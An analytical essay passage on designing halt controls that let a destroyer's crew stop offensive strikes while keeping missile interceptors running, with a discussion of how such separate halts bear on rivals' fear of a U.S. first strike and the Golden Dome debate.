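Stopping only the strikes is best. It adds four expected deaths on the ship because the trucks may fire again, but it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the civilians are there is above 10%. If the ship's only halt control stops everything, the crew should never use it in this situation, because even if the civilians are certainly there, stopping everything leads to 120 deaths and letting everything continue leads to 48. Stopping the attack is therefore practical only if the strikes have a separate halt.

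The threshold for halting the strikes depends on how much of a second salvo the ship's interceptors would stop. It rises to 50% if they would stop only half, and to 100% if the ship would have no interceptors left. A captain who is running out of interceptors therefore has the strongest reason to call the strikes defensive, and may be right that they save lives.

Exempting protective strikes would still be unwise, because many commanders could honestly say that a strike protects somebody, and the exemption would soon cover most strikes. A rule limited to weapons in flight will sometimes make a useful strike too easy to halt, but it is much harder to abuse. Headquarters can consider the danger to the ship before ordering a halt.

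Now suppose an enemy patrol plane 200 km away is guiding the missiles, and headquarters orders the ship to stop attacking but keep defending itself. The crew has selected automatic mode for incoming missiles and approves all other shots by hand. Whether the crew may still fire at the plane depends on how the rule defines defense.

| A shot counts as defense if | Shots at incoming missiles | Shots at the trucks | A shot at the patrol plane |
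|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from a destroyer | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| It uses an SM-6 | Continue, if they use SM-6s | Continue | Continue, if it uses an SM-6 |
| The target is within 50 km of the ship | Wait until the missiles are that close | Stop | Stop |
| The system is in automatic mode | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| The target is a weapon in flight toward the ship | Continue | Stop | Stop |

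Stopping the shot at the plane may lead to deaths, since its crew could guide a second salvo more accurately. But the plane could be an airliner, and headquarters can lift the halt for that one target if it is sure the plane is not one.

The rule based on mode and the rule based on target lead to the same result only because of the crew's settings. If the crew had also put the strikes in automatic mode, the rule based on mode would have let the strikes continue.

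Aegis would also have to keep defending without the strikes. If it had been planning on the trucks being destroyed soon, it might have reserved too few interceptors for a second salvo, and it couldn't recover any SM-6s already fired at trucks. Designers could reduce this danger by having the computer keep a plan ready that uses only interceptors.

A crew that hears only "halt" has to guess what to stop. In this example the best guess is to stop the strikes and keep intercepting, but that would be disastrous if headquarters had called because an interceptor was heading for an airliner. Headquarters should say "strikes only" or name the target. But if the crew couldn't destroy its SM-6s in flight, even a clear order would come too late for the people beside the trucks.

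### Whether rivals would fear a first strike

A state that can halt its offensive weapons but not its defenses may look readier to strike first. Jervis pointed out that nuclear weapons reverse the usual sense of offense and defense. Each side holds back partly because the other could retaliate against its cities, so a state that could protect its cities would have less reason to hold back.

China and Russia accuse the United States and its allies of seeking this advantage. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) describes a strategy of striking first and then using missile defenses against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike." In the statement, the two governments also complain that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China,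 Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. They objected again in 2026 that Golden Dome would destroy missiles "before they are launched," according to the Miami Herald.

Both governments want to discourage an American shield, and Russia has its own missile defenses around Moscow. The general in charge of Golden Dome says its priorities are stopping surprise attacks on leaders and attacks by rogue states, the Arms Control Association reports. But Trump's order also calls for defense against "peer" adversaries. A rival has to plan for what a shield could do as well as what officials say about it.

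A shield too small to blunt a full attack can still stop many of the missiles a rival has left after a first strike. According to Scoles, the Congressional Budget Office found that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites. Suppose a country with that shield faces a rival that has 300 missiles with one warhead each. If the rival fires them all, 290 get through. If a first strike destroys 95% of them, the rival has 15 left to fire, and five get through.

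Making the shield harder to halt changes this very little. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has wrongly halted the shield when the 15 missiles come, and making it harder to halt would cut that chance to 1%. The average number that get through would fall from 5.5 to 5.1. The shield stops 9.5 missiles on average without the change, so the change would stop only 0.4 more. A cautious rival probably already assumes that the United States would keep its shield running during a nuclear war.

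The rival would have much more reason to fear the system if the rule also covered strikes on missiles "prior to launch," because the first strike itself would then be hard to halt. This is another good reason to limit the rule to intercepting weapons already in flight, though the disputes over Aegis Ashore suggest that a promise about software would not fully reassure Russia or China.

Being able to halt attacks without halting defenses could also make war less dangerous for both sides. Suppose a government attacks because of a false warning, then discovers the mistake when the other side's missiles are already on their way. If stopping the attack also meant turning off its missile defenses, its leaders would hesitate for the same reason as the destroyer's crew. If the defenses stay on, they can stop the attack at once without exposing their own cities, and fewer weapons reach the other side.

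The United States can't recall its intercontinental missiles after launch, so a halt would affect only bombers, missiles still in their silos and any weapons that accept orders in flight.

It is also an argument for separate halts, not for making the defensive halt harder to use. A single officer could be allowed to stop the interceptors, as long as stopping the attack did not require stopping them too. An easy defensive halt would be especially useful after a ceasefire, when both sides' aircraft may still be flying home and an automated defense that shot one down could restart the war.
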